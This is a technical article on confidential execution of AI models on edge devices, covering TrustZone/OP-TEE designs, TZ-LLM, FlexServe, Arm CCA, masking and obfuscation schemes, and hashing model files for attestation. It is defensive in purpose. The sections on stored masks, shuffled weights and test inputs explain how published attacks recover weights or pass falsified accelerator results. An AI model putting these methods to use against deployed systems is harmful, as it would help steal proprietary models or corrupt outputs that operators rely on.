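A device usually sets aside its secure memory at start-up and keeps it reserved until the next restart. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?*, somnus2021 asked how to change the size of the memory that the secure and normal worlds share. The reply pointed to the setting for TZ-DRAM, the region that holds the secure world, and gave its default as 80 MB, a hundredth of the size of an 8 GB model.

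The maker can change this figure. NVIDIA's *Miscellaneous Configuration* lists the region's size as an ordinary boot configuration parameter. Other platforms also have small defaults that developers can raise. An example set-up in OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* dedicates 32 MB to OP-TEE. Apache Teaclave's *Expanding TA Secure Memory on QEMUv8* describes how its developers modified an emulator, Trusted Firmware-A and OP-TEE to raise the emulator's limit for trusted applications from 7 to 27 MB.

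Fitting gigabytes into secure memory may be harder. In the forum thread *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications*, a developer wanted to keep 1.3 GB in the secure world of an older Jetson, where the default was 16 MB. The reply suggested 128 or 256 MB.

A large reservation also leaves less memory for Linux. According to NVIDIA, a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB has about 7.6 GB left after the usual reservations, and can run language models of up to about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits under Linux. The weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take 5 GB at that precision. If the maker reserved 5 GB for the secure world, Linux would have about 2.6 GB left, even while the model was idle.

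**Protected regions.** The secure world could avoid reserving memory permanently by borrowing it from Linux when a request arrives. But the hardware that Wang and colleagues describe can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken block of physical addresses. (Arm's TZC-400 has nine, counting the default region that covers all other addresses.) Linux scatters its data across memory in 4 KB pages, so to free an 8 GB block on a busy device, it may have to move up to two million pages, copying each one and correcting every reference to it. NVIDIA's chips have their own memory controller, so the number of regions may differ on the camera.

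OP-TEE uses tables of limited size to translate each trusted application's addresses into physical addresses. An application can therefore be too large for the tables even when secure memory has room for it.

A trusted application under OP-TEE cannot start a second thread, so a model inside it runs on one processor core at a time, however many cores the chip has.

Most edge devices run models on a graphics processor or a *neural processing unit* (NPU), a circuit built for the multiplications in neural networks. Phones normally assign the NPU to Linux at start-up because ordinary applications use it for object detection, photo editing and other tasks, so a model in the secure world can use only the CPU cores. On the board that Wang and colleagues used, the CPU took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt before Llama-3-8B could begin its answer.

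This last limit matters most for a large model. If a device maker reserved 10 GB at boot, Llama-3-8B would fit and the system would not need to free any memory blocks, but the user would still wait almost three minutes for the first word.

### An image classifier in OP-TEE on Jetson AGX Orin

The camera's own module has run a small model in the secure world. In October 2026, Vandenberghe and colleagues published tests on a Jetson AGX Orin with NVIDIA's version of OP-TEE 4.2.0. They first converted MobileNetV2 to C code and compiled it as a trusted application, but OP-TEE could not load the 14.9 MiB application because it did not fit into the translation tables. They cite another developer who had the same problem with an application of about 4 MB.

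Vandenberghe and colleagues then used WebAssembly, a portable program format that compilers for more than seventy languages can produce. A WebAssembly program needs a *runtime*, which translates its instructions for the device's processor. Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues (2022) had already built a runtime for TrustZone, called WaTZ, which ran programs at roughly half their native speed. WaTZ worked on only one NXP board and needed a network connection at start-up, because it released keys only after remote attestation. Vandenberghe and colleagues moved WaTZ to the Jetson, updated it and made it work offline.

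In their design, the trusted application contains only the runtime. The model arrives later, as data:

1. A compiler turns the model into C code, and another turns the C code into WebAssembly.
2. The model's distributor encrypts and signs the result.
3. Linux copies the encrypted file into shared memory.
4. The trusted application checks the signature, decrypts the file with a key derived from one in the fuses, and runs it.

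MobileNetV2, run this way in the secure world, took 5.6% longer per image than in the same runtime under Linux. The runtime itself caused a much larger slowdown, since a native program under Linux was about twice as fast as either. A suite of small numerical programs, which did fit into OP-TEE in native form, ran 2.6% slower there than under Linux. Switching the suite from native code to WebAssembly inside OP-TEE slowed it by 22%. Ordinary computation is therefore nearly as fast in the secure world as outside it, provided the program needs only one core.

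The runtime obtains memory with mmap, a function that OP-TEE offers as an extension to the standard interface. This memory comes from outside the application's own share, so a model that takes a lot of it leaves less for other trusted applications. Vandenberghe and colleagues describe this as a denial of service. On the street camera, the application that signs the counts, or even the firmware TPM, might fail to get memory while the model is running.

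The compiler that produces the C code supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, the model format it reads. The runtime has no threads and can't use the Jetson's graphics processor, which is the usual reason for buying a Jetson. A maker could use it to classify an occasional image, but it would probably be too slow to run a detector on live video. Even a small language model, with 1 billion parameters at 8 bits each, would be about seventy times the size of MobileNetV2.

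### TZ-LLM: loading a language model while it runs

TZ-LLM, built by Wang and colleagues, runs models of that size and larger on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU. The board's secure world runs an operating system from the OpenHarmony project instead of OP-TEE. The model runs in a trusted application based on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models.

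A language model works in two stages. During *prefill* it processes the whole prompt, and during *decoding* it produces the answer one token at a time. The user first notices the *time to first token*, which includes loading and prefill. For Llama-3-8B, a simple design that loads the model at each request adds 11.6 seconds of start-up:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| start the software and prepare the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 2.3 |
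| free an unbroken block of memory | up to 4.2 |
| read the file from storage | about 4.2 |
| decrypt it | 0.9 |

Start-up time hardly matters when prefill takes 164 seconds. But the NPU makes prefill 12.5 times as fast, cutting it to about 13 seconds, and start-up then accounts for almost half of the wait. A design that shortens only prefill or only start-up would still feel slow.

TZ-LLM shortens the start by overlapping the steps. A language model consists of layers that always run in the same order, so the trusted application knows which weights it will need next. It can load layer 2 while computing layer 1. If a model has *n* layers, and each takes *l* seconds to load and *c* seconds to compute, then

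one after the other: T = n × (l + c)

overlapped: T = l + c + (n − 1) × max(l, c)

With four layers and one second for each step, the total falls from 8 seconds to 5.

Scheduling is harder in practice because freeing memory and decrypting use the same processor cores that do part of the computation. TZ-LLM gives priority to any computation that is ready, and otherwise prepares the weights needed soonest. It also splits long memory jobs into short pieces so it can interrupt them. With other programs filling the memory, this schedule came within 10% of the theoretical minimum time.

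The loading order also keeps the memory for the weights in one unbroken block. The block grows at one end as layers arrive, and when Linux needs memory back, the secure world releases the last layers first. The early layers can stay in memory so that computation for the next request can start at once.

Linux controls the file system, so it reads the encrypted weights from storage and writes them straight into the newly freed memory while that memory is still open to Linux. The secure world then closes the memory to Linux and decrypts the weights in place. This way, Linux handles only encrypted data, and the system doesn't have to copy 8 GB from one buffer to another.

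TZ-LLM also gets around the one-thread limit. Each thread in the trusted application has a partner thread in Linux, which enters the secure world through a secure monitor call so that the trusted thread can run on its core. Linux schedules the threads, but the secure world holds their contents and the locks that control their order. A hostile Linux can therefore delay the model but can't make its threads run in a harmful order.

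### Sharing the NPU with Linux

Wang and colleagues decided against sharing the NPU between the two worlds by installing a full driver in each. The secure world would have to trust the Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it depends on, which total about 60,000 lines of code. Each handover would also take 32 milliseconds, because the driver taking over has to set up the device again.

TZ-LLM splits the driver instead. The Linux driver continues to manage power and decide whose turn it is. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines only starts jobs and collects their results. One job goes as follows:

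1. The trusted application prepares the job in secure memory, and the secure driver puts an empty placeholder into Linux's queue.
2. When the placeholder's turn comes, Linux hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver closes the NPU's controls to Linux and waits for any Linux job still running to finish.
4. Only then does it let the NPU access secure memory.
5. It checks that the job is the next one in sequence, runs it, and returns the NPU to Linux.

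Steps 3 and 4 must happen in that order because if the NPU gained access to secure memory while a Linux job was still running, that job could copy the model's weights into ordinary memory. The check in step 5 stops Linux from repeating jobs or changing their order.

On three sets of realistic requests, TZ-LLM cut the time to first token by 76% to 91% compared with the simple design, which loads everything first and computes on the CPU. Decoding was only 1% to 23% faster because the model handles one token at a time, which leaves much of the NPU idle.

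Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage at each request, TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token and decoded 1% to 5% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory all the time, TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token for short prompts, but only 13% to 19% longer for prompts of 512 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also ran an object detector and an image classifier on the NPU under Linux at the same time as the protected language model. These two programs slowed down by at most 3.8% more than when all the models shared the NPU under Linux. A robot could therefore run its vision models under Linux and a valuable language model in the secure world on the same chip.

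The driver split depends on the device. Wang and colleagues examined the open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that the same split would work there. A Jetson would need its graphics processor's driver split, which they did not attempt.

### FlexServe: protecting scattered pages

TZ-LLM hides the time it takes to free an unbroken block of memory, while *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for one. Their system used OP-TEE 4.5.0 on a NanoPC-T6, a board with 16 GB of memory and an NPU. With 8 GB already in use, freeing another 8 GB in one piece took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation of scattered pages.

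TrustZone's controller can't protect scattered pages, but a hypervisor can. When a hypervisor is active, the processor translates every address that Linux uses in two stages:

physical address = S2(S1(virtual address))

Linux controls the first table, S1, and FlexServe adds a small hypervisor that controls the second, S2. When the model needs a page, the hypervisor deletes it from S2, so Linux has no address that leads to it. The hypervisor also removes the page from the tables that devices use for direct memory access. TrustZone still treats the page as ordinary memory, which the secure world can always read, so OP-TEE can give it to the trusted application that runs the model. Protecting 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds.

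Wang and colleagues had considered the same technique but rejected it. In their tests, the second translation slowed programs under Linux by 2% on average and by almost 10% in the worst case, for as long as it was active. Freeing a block slows Linux only at the start of a request. With four threads, they could free memory at 3.8 GB per second, faster than their board read the model from storage, so the two steps could overlap without adding delay.

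Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.5%, which they avoid by switching off the second translation when nobody is using the model. Before switching it on again, code at EL3 compares a hash of the hypervisor with a stored value, since Linux could have altered the hypervisor in the meantime. This takes about 3 milliseconds. But Wang and colleagues point out that switching off the translation also removes the protection, so the secure world has to erase any weights in those pages first. The next request has to load them from storage again.

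The better choice depends on how full the memory is. With no other programs using memory, FlexServe started about as quickly as a TrustZone design with overlapped loading and an NPU. As memory filled up, its advantage grew until it started about three times as fast. On a phone, other programs usually take up much of the memory. Wu and colleagues found that a phone with 16 GB was using 8.8 GB right after start-up. A street camera that runs the same few programs all day can have enough free memory to make the older TrustZone design acceptable.

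FlexServe keeps the Linux NPU driver but moves it into an isolated compartment while the secure world is using the NPU. During that time, Linux can't reach the driver or the NPU's controls, and the NPU can access only protected pages. A switch takes 0.21 milliseconds. Linux may be able to change the driver's code at other times, so a device maker who adopts this design should have the hypervisor check that code at every switch.

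FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast, on average, as a simple TrustZone design. Much of this gain comes from the NPU, which the simple design does not use. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 128-token prompt, the computation alone took 30 seconds on the CPU and 1.9 seconds on the NPU. FlexServe was 2.44 times as fast as a TrustZone design that already used an NPU and overlapped loading with computation. This second comparison is a fairer measure of FlexServe's memory management, although it used the team's own version of such a design, not TZ-LLM itself.

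With fast allocation and an NPU, storage becomes the main limit on startup time. Reading 8 GB took 3.3 seconds on this board, so a cold start takes at least that long. FlexServe therefore keeps weights in memory when it can, and Linux notifies it when other programs need the space. Ordinary programs kept 97% of their normal speed. When the secure world instead reserved 8 GB permanently, a database under Linux lost 43% of its throughput.

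FlexServe can also sign the hashes of each request and its response together, so a remote party can check that the protected model gave that response to that request. For the camera's operator, this signature would be stronger evidence than a signature on counts that Linux calculated. But an intruder on Linux could still replace the picture before it reached the model.

### Added trusted code and excluded attacks

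Each of these systems protects a model from Linux by adding code that must have no serious flaws, and that code's level of privilege matters more than its size.

| | WebAssembly runtime on Jetson | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the trusted application | the runtime and the model's own program | llama.cpp with about 2,200 added lines, and the OpenSSL cryptography library | 8,300 lines |
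| With higher privilege | nothing new | 112 lines in the secure world's operating system | 4,500 lines at EL2 and EL3 |
| Accelerator | none | NPU | NPU |

TZ-LLM adds a large program, llama.cpp, but runs it at the lowest privilege level. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it could steal the model, but would still need another flaw to reach the keys of other trusted applications. The secure NPU driver also runs without special privilege and can access only the memory for its own jobs. FlexServe's model software is smaller, but part of its monitor runs at EL3, where a flaw could give an attacker control of both worlds. The WebAssembly design adds no code with more privilege than a trusted application, which makes it the easiest to accept on a camera that already depends on OP-TEE for its identity.

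All three designs leave physical attacks out of scope. If a board lacks the memory encryption that Jetson Orin has, someone holding it could cut the power and read the weights from the memory chips before the data fades. The designs also leave out *side channels*, which reveal secrets through timing or other traces of a computation. TZ-LLM adds two side channels, because Linux can observe how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues note that this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe prevents Linux from stopping the model.

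### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's successor to TrustZone, the *Confidential Compute Architecture* (CCA), removes the need for unbroken blocks of memory in hardware. Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues explain in *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA* that it adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The *Realm world* holds protected environments called Realms, each of which can contain its own operating system and applications. The *Root world* holds the monitor at EL3 that switches between the other worlds.

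CCA divides memory into small blocks called granules. A table records which world each granule belongs to, and the hardware checks this table when software accesses memory. A model's weights can therefore be scattered across memory, as in FlexServe, but no hypervisor has to hide the pages from Linux. The ordinary hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time each Realm gets, but it can't read the Realm's contents. A small program in the Realm world, the *Realm Management Monitor*, carries out the hypervisor's requests and isolates the Realms from each other.

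With CCA, the device maker and the model's owner don't have to trust each other as much. Under TrustZone, a company that wants its model in the secure world needs the device maker's permission to install a trusted application there, and the maker has to accept a large new program next to its keys. Under CCA, the model runs in its own Realm, so a flaw in its software doesn't expose the secure world, and OP-TEE can't read its weights. A camera could hold models from two competing companies, and neither could read the other's.

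CCA also includes remote attestation, which TrustZone leaves to the device maker. A Realm can request a signed token that describes the platform and the Realm's initial state. Ferro and colleagues propose going further and deriving each Realm's keys from its software, using the DICE scheme:

secret_N = F(secret_(N−1) ‖ hash_N)

F is a one-way function, and hash_N is the measurement of the next piece of software. The chain begins with a secret in the chip, so a changed model program gets different keys, just as changed firmware does. One example use is running a machine-learning model on an edge device with its weights, prompts and answers inside a Realm.

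Some of the old limits remain. The hypervisor can still keep a Realm from running. Ferro and colleagues rely on CCA's memory encryption to protect against an attacker who passively records memory traffic, but their threat model excludes attackers who probe the chip's internal connections. Without an accelerator that can safely access the Realm's memory, a large model inside the Realm will be as slow as one running on the processor cores under TrustZone.

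The larger obstacle for now is that edge devices lack the hardware. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that processors with this kind of protection were not yet available in mobile devices. An update can't add this protection to Jetson Orin, because the granule checks are part of the processor. Jetson AGX Thor has the S-EL2 level that Orin lacks, according to NVIDIA, but that level alone doesn't provide Realms.

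Some Android phones offer a partial substitute, the *protected virtual machine*, in which a hypervisor hides a guest system's memory from the main operating system. An earlier system, ASGARD, runs neural networks in such a machine and gives it direct access to the NPU. Wu and colleagues object that the guest's own operating system takes up memory and that the hypervisor slows the phone even when no model is running. But the approach needs no new processor, so a maker whose device already has such a hypervisor could use it while waiting for CCA.

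## Protecting only part of a model, its key or its hash

A maker who can't fit a model into secure memory can still give the secure world a smaller job. It can do part of the model's computation (*partial shielding*), keep only the key that decrypts the model, or help to record a hash of the model file. These arrangements differ in which of three properties they provide:

- *Secrecy of the weights*: someone who controls Linux cannot obtain the weights.
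- *Integrity of the computation*: the secure world notices if the accelerator returns a wrong result.
- *Knowledge of the model*: a remote party can find out which model the device loaded.

The street camera's maker cares most about secrecy, because the contractor might sell the vision model. The operator cares more about the other two. Most research has addressed the maker's problem. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences guard against theft of models and similar property, while about a quarter of the attacks attempt it.

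### Early ways of splitting a model

Most of a neural network's computation is in its *linear layers*, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. The non-linear steps between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, take much less computation.

DarkneTZ, by Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), runs the layers nearest the output in the secure world and the rest outside it. ShadowNet (2023) keeps the non-linear steps there and sends disguised linear layers to the accelerator.

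Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five designs that protect only part of a model by trying to steal the models. Their stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without seeing any weights. Copies of unprotected models were 4.24 times as accurate, so the designs gave little protection. Companies usually build a private model by training a public one further, which changes weights throughout the network. A thief can therefore learn a lot from the exposed layers and fill in the hidden ones from the public model.

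Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the secure world, and the maker trains only small private additions, which run inside it. In their tests, stealing this model was as hard as stealing one that ran entirely inside the secure world, and TEESlice had less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs. But the maker has to train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice can't protect a finished one.

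### Masking one layer

Other designs send every linear layer to the accelerator but hide the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, introduced the method. To compute *Wx*, where *W* is the weight matrix and *x* the input:

1. **Mask.** The secure world picks a random *m* and sends *x + m*.
2. **Offload.** The accelerator returns *W(x + m)*.
3. **Restore.** The secure world subtracts *Wm*, which leaves *Wx*, because *W(x + m) = Wx + Wm*.

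Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input is *x* = (4, 5), and the mask is *m* = (10, 7).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mask | (4, 5) + (10, 7) | (14, 12) |
| offload | (2·14 + 1·12, 1·14 + 3·12) | (40, 50) |
| effect of the mask | (2·10 + 1·7, 1·10 + 3·7) | (27, 31) |
| restore | (40, 50) − (27, 31) | (13, 19) |

Multiplying *W* by (4, 5) directly also gives (13, 19).

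With ordinary addition, the sum can reveal something about *x*. If masks range from 0 to 100 and the accelerator receives a sum of 3, the input was at most 3. Real systems therefore use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 101, every remainder from 0 to 100 is equally likely whatever the input was. Tramèr and Boneh used the prime 2^24 − 3 and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

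Slalom's mask hides the input but not the weights, because the accelerator still has *W*. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) protects the weights by shuffling them before the model reaches the device. In the example, swapping the columns of *W* gives the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), which produce the right answer only if the input is swapped too, to (5, 4). The secure world holds the secret order and rearranges each input to match. If it sent (5, 4) openly, an observer who knew the original input could see the swap, so it adds the mask and sends (12, 14) instead.

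### What a fresh mask costs

The secure world can restore the result only if it has *Wm*, and computing *Wm* takes as many multiplications as computing *Wx*. One layer of LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so each product takes about 59 million multiplications. If the secure world computes *Wm* for every input, using the accelerator saves it no computation. It also needs the whole matrix in secure memory, which takes 224 MB for this layer.

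Saini, Jiang and Liu, in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), tested LLaMA-3 8B on a server with Intel's SGX. With fresh masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token from a 128-token prompt.

A device can prepare masks while it is idle. Slalom does this, using each mask once and storing the encrypted values of *Wm* outside the protected memory. Judging by the measurements on SGX, preparing enough masks for a 128-token prompt and a 500-token answer would take 15 to 25 minutes and about 330 MB of storage. That would be feasible for a device that answers a few questions a day, but not for a camera that analyses live video.

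The tempting shortcut is to store a small set of masks, for example ten, together with their effects, and mix them differently each time:

m = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₁₀m₁₀

Wm = a₁(Wm₁) + a₂(Wm₂) + … + a₁₀(Wm₁₀)

The coefficients a₁ to a₁₀ are new random numbers for every input. The secure world needs only about 184,000 multiplications and 0.7 MB for this layer. The time to first token fell from 187 to 3.61 seconds.

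### Why stored masks fail

The mixed masks look random but are all built from the same ten. The weakness is easiest to see in the small example with a single stored mask, (10, 7). Every mask is then a multiple of (10, 7), and for any such multiple, 7 times the first number minus 10 times the second is zero. An observer can apply this formula to a masked input, and the mask drops out:

- the input (4, 5) gives 7·4 − 10·5 = −22
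- with the mask (10, 7), the accelerator sees (14, 12), which gives 7·14 − 10·12 = −22
- with the mask (30, 21), it sees (34, 26), which gives 7·34 − 10·26 = −22

The observer has learned something about the input that no choice of multiple can hide. In the LLaMA layer, ten stored masks can hide at most 10 of the 14,336 dimensions, so 14,326 independent formulas of this kind remain. The observer can use them to work out how the secure world rearranges its inputs, and therefore how to unshuffle the weights.

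Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took 101 minutes. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system.

Storing more masks only delayed the attack in proportion to their number, and mixing a random selection of them each time didn't stop it. The attack requires no flaw in the secure world and no similar public model, but it does require masks to be reused. The team attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard with ten stored masks. A version that used each mask only once would escape this attack, but it would have to prepare a new mask for every use.

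### Checking the accelerator's answers

An intruder who controls the accelerator can also return false results. The systems Soter and TSQP detect this by sending test inputs among the real ones. The secure world has the correct answers to the tests, and the intruder isn't supposed to be able to tell which inputs are tests. To save time, the secure world creates each test by combining inputs from a small stored set, which holds ten in Soter.

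These tests have the same weakness as the stored masks. Saini and colleagues could recognise the tests because they all came from the same ten inputs. An attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else without the secure world reporting a problem.

Slalom uses a different check, named after the mathematician Freivalds, which reuses a secret safely. The secure world picks secret numbers *s* and computes *t = sW* once, in advance. When the accelerator returns a result *y* for the input *x*, the secure world tests whether

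s · y = t · x

With *s* = (1, 2), the example gives *t* = (4, 7). The correct result (13, 19) passes, since 1·13 + 2·19 = 51 and 4·4 + 7·5 = 51. A false result of (13, 20) gives 53 and fails. For the LLaMA layer, the check would take about 18,000 multiplications instead of 59 million. The accelerator never receives *s* or anything computed from it, so it can't recover *s* by collecting messages, as it could recover the test inputs. Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer and calculated that a false result would pass the checks in a 50-layer network less than once in 22 billion attempts.

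The secure world computes *t* from the approved weights, so the check also fails if the accelerator uses a different model. The check would help the camera's operator more than any scheme for hiding weights. For VGG16, a 550 MB image classifier, the protected part needed only 36 MB, and checked inference ran up to 20 times as fast as running the whole model inside SGX. Nobody has shown the same speeds on a Jetson, where data would have to cross between the worlds at every layer.

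### Disguised weights and newer designs

Shuffled weights have a second weakness that doesn't depend on masks. Adding a random number to every weight would disguise *W* most securely, but removing the effect would again take as much computation as the layer itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that designers have instead combined four changes that need little computation: reordering columns, rescaling them, altering a few entries and adding a simple pattern. None of these hides the direction of the columns well. For example, rescaling turns the column (2, 1) into (6, 3), which points the same way, so an attacker can match it with the corresponding column of the public model.

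Zhou and colleagues tested five published designs, including TransLinkGuard and TSQP, and defeated all of them with one attack. The stolen models averaged at least 90.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% for copies made without the weights. They also propose a stronger disguise for the weights, which reduced the stolen models' average accuracy to 62.2%. However, they tested it only against the existing attack, and future attackers will know how the new disguise works.

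ArrowCloak, another of the five, was published in 2025 to stop attackers from matching directions and was defeated by August 2026. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, reports that removing these additions takes 40.7% of the running time. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated and removed the secret vector, which they could do because all columns share it. They then matched at least 99.92% of the columns with those of the public model, without querying the protected model.

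*MirageNet*, by Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), splits the weights of image models into shared and individual parts, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The paper reports no loss of accuracy and 71% of the speed of its baseline, compared with 56% for the earlier GroupCover. It also reports that stolen copies were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made without the weights. A thief who finds the disguised weights misleading can ignore them, so the protection is no better than complete secrecy. The tests covered small image classifiers, and the paper is an unfinished draft with placeholder text in its abstract. The design also subtracts mask effects computed in advance, so a maker would have to avoid using any mask twice.

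A graphics processor with its own protected mode would make these disguises unnecessary. This mode slows most language model queries by less than 7% on NVIDIA's Hopper server chips, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Edge devices such as Jetson Orin don't have it, so their makers have to choose between weak secrecy at full speed and strong secrecy at the lower speeds described in the previous section.

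### Keeping only the key in the secure world

A simpler arrangement encrypts the model file and keeps the key under OP-TEE. Thistle, a company that sells security software for embedded devices, documents one version:

1. A loader program in Linux passes the encrypted file to a trusted application.
2. The trusted application decrypts it with an AES-256 key from OP-TEE's secure storage.
3. The decrypted weights go into a buffer in the Linux kernel.
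4. A kernel module lets a program read the buffer only if the program has a valid signature.

The model can then run on the accelerator at full speed, without masks or extra work per layer. The encryption protects the weights while the camera is off, provided the key can't be extracted from the chip.

Once the model is running, the weights are in normal-world memory, and only Linux protects them. Thistle's design depends on secure boot and on settings that stop even root from reading kernel memory, inspecting other programs or loading unsigned kernel modules. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check entirely if these protections are missing. When they are in place, an intruder needs a flaw in the kernel or in the signed program that runs the model. That program processes pictures from the street, so a bug in its image decoder might be enough. The accelerator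 also needs the weights, and on a Jetson it uses the same memory chips as Linux.

Encryption also doesn't guarantee that the file is unchanged. Thistle uses AES in counter mode, which combines each bit of the file with a bit of a secret stream. If someone flips a bit in the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights, and counter mode alone doesn't detect this. An attacker who knows the file's layout could damage chosen layers without learning the key. The maker should add a message authentication code, as NVIDIA does for its key blob, so that the trusted application could reject altered files. An older model encrypted with the same key would still pass unless the application also checked a version number.

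### Measuring the model file

The operator's most direct option is to hash the model file and record the hash in a PCR. This doesn't hide the weights, but it adds no overhead once the model has loaded. Two Linux mechanisms can help.

The *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA) hashes a file when a program opens it. It adds the file's name and hash to a list and extends PCR10 with a hash of the new entry. The operator checks this list against a quote, as with the boot event log, and looks for the model's entry. IMA's usual built-in policy covers programs, libraries and files that root reads. If the counting program runs under an ordinary account, as it should, IMA won't hash the model unless the maker adds a rule for it. IMA can also refuse to open files without a valid signature, but the maker has to turn on this function separately.

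*dm-verity* protects a whole read-only partition. When building the software, the maker divides the partition into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one. These hashes are packed into blocks, which are hashed in turn, and this repeats until only one hash remains, the *root hash*. For an 8 GB partition, this takes three layers of hash blocks and adds less than 1% to its size. Whenever Linux reads a block from storage, dm-verity checks it against the hashes above it, up to the root, and the read fails if even one bit has changed.

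Hashing the whole file first would delay the camera's start, whereas dm-verity checks only what the camera reads. But dm-verity's root hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it. On the Jetson, the maker can put it in the initrd. UEFI checks the initrd's signature, so this extends secure boot to the vision model.

dm-verity blocks altered data but doesn't tell the operator anything. To create evidence, a script in the initrd can extend an unused PCR with the root hash, or with the hash of the model file:

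PCR_new = H(0 ‖ H(model))

The 0 is the register's starting value. The operator can calculate the expected result from a copy of the approved model. The script must wait until the fTPM's driver is ready, which IMA failed to do in the developer's test on Orin Nano. It must also run before the network starts, so that no intruder can extend the register first.

The contractor could still reinstall an old, validly signed initrd and exploit its flaw to enter the approved hash while loading a different model. The operator should therefore also require evidence of which kernel and initrd the device booted.

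### From the hashed file to the weights in use

Even an honest hash describes a file on disk, while the accelerator uses numbers in memory, and several things can go wrong in between.

If a script hashes the model file and the counting program opens it a minute later, someone with write access can swap the file in between. dm-verity prevents this by checking each block as Linux reads it, but it doesn't check the blocks again once they are in memory.

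An intruder with root could also open the approved model file, so that IMA records it, and then have the program run a different model received over the network. IMA's measurement list will look normal if that model is never stored in a file that IMA's rules cover.

An intruder who controls the kernel can also change the weights after loading, and no register records this.

Converting a model can give copies of it different hashes, even without an attacker. Jetson developers often use TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for compiling a model for a particular graphics processor. It times different methods and chooses the fastest, so its output can vary between builds. If every camera compiles its own copy, the operator has no single reference hash to check them against. The maker can avoid this by compiling the model once for each type of module and distributing that file.

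A matching hash is therefore evidence that the camera read the approved file, but not that the approved weights produced today's counts. Of the arrangements in this section, only Slalom's check tests the weights that the accelerator uses.

| Arrangement | Secrecy of the weights | Integrity of the computation | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled weights with masks | broken if masks repeat, and weak against matching with a public model | only with a separate check | no |
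| TEESlice | yes, for the private additions | only with a separate check | only for the private additions, if the secure world reports their hash |
| Slalom with Freivalds' check | no | yes | yes, if the secure world reports which weights it checks against |
| only the key in the secure world | on disk, but not in use | no | only if the trusted application authenticates the file and reports the result |
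| IMA with PCR10 | no | no | the file that a program opened, if a rule covers it |
| dm-verity with the root hash in a PCR | no | no | the contents of the partition, but not the weights in memory |

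## Which claims about an AI system the evidence supports

Suppose the street camera's maker has recorded the vision model's hash in a register, and this morning's quote matches every reference value. In a dispute over road funding, the operator wants to state, "This camera ran model M with its filter on and produced output O at this time." O is the vehicle count for one hour, and the filter is a program that blurs faces and number plates before any picture leaves the camera.

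A quote contains register values, a nonce and a signature, but no pictures or counts. To get from the quote to the statement, the operator needs these premises:

1. Only this camera can sign with the attestation key.
2. The register values describe the software that the camera actually started.
3. Nobody has altered that software since.
4. The registers cover M, the filter and every setting that changes what they do.
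5. The signature also covers O and ties it to a time.
6. M counted vehicles in real pictures of the junction.
7. The operator has all of the camera's records.
8. No other device produced O.

The operator needs a complete set of records to add up a month of counts or conclude that no lorries passed at night, though a claim about one hour doesn't strictly need one.

### Measuring the model, the filter and their settings

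If the maker measures the blurring program but leaves its settings in an ordinary file, an intruder can change "blur = on" to "blur = off" without changing the program's hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that such gaps may be the most likely way for these systems to fail. The essay cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of flaws. Start-up options and environment variables that can switch off a safeguard matter as much as the program file.

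A measured filter might also never run. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, addresses this by having the hardware measure its configuration file, which the first program to start then enforces. The camera's maker could do something similar by storing the settings on the dm-verity partition and building counting and blurring into one program, so that neither runs without the other.

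A vision model outputs numbers, and a separate file maps them to labels, such as 3 to "bus" and 4 to "car". If someone swaps those two labels, the counts of buses and cars will be wrong even though the hash of the model's weights is still correct.

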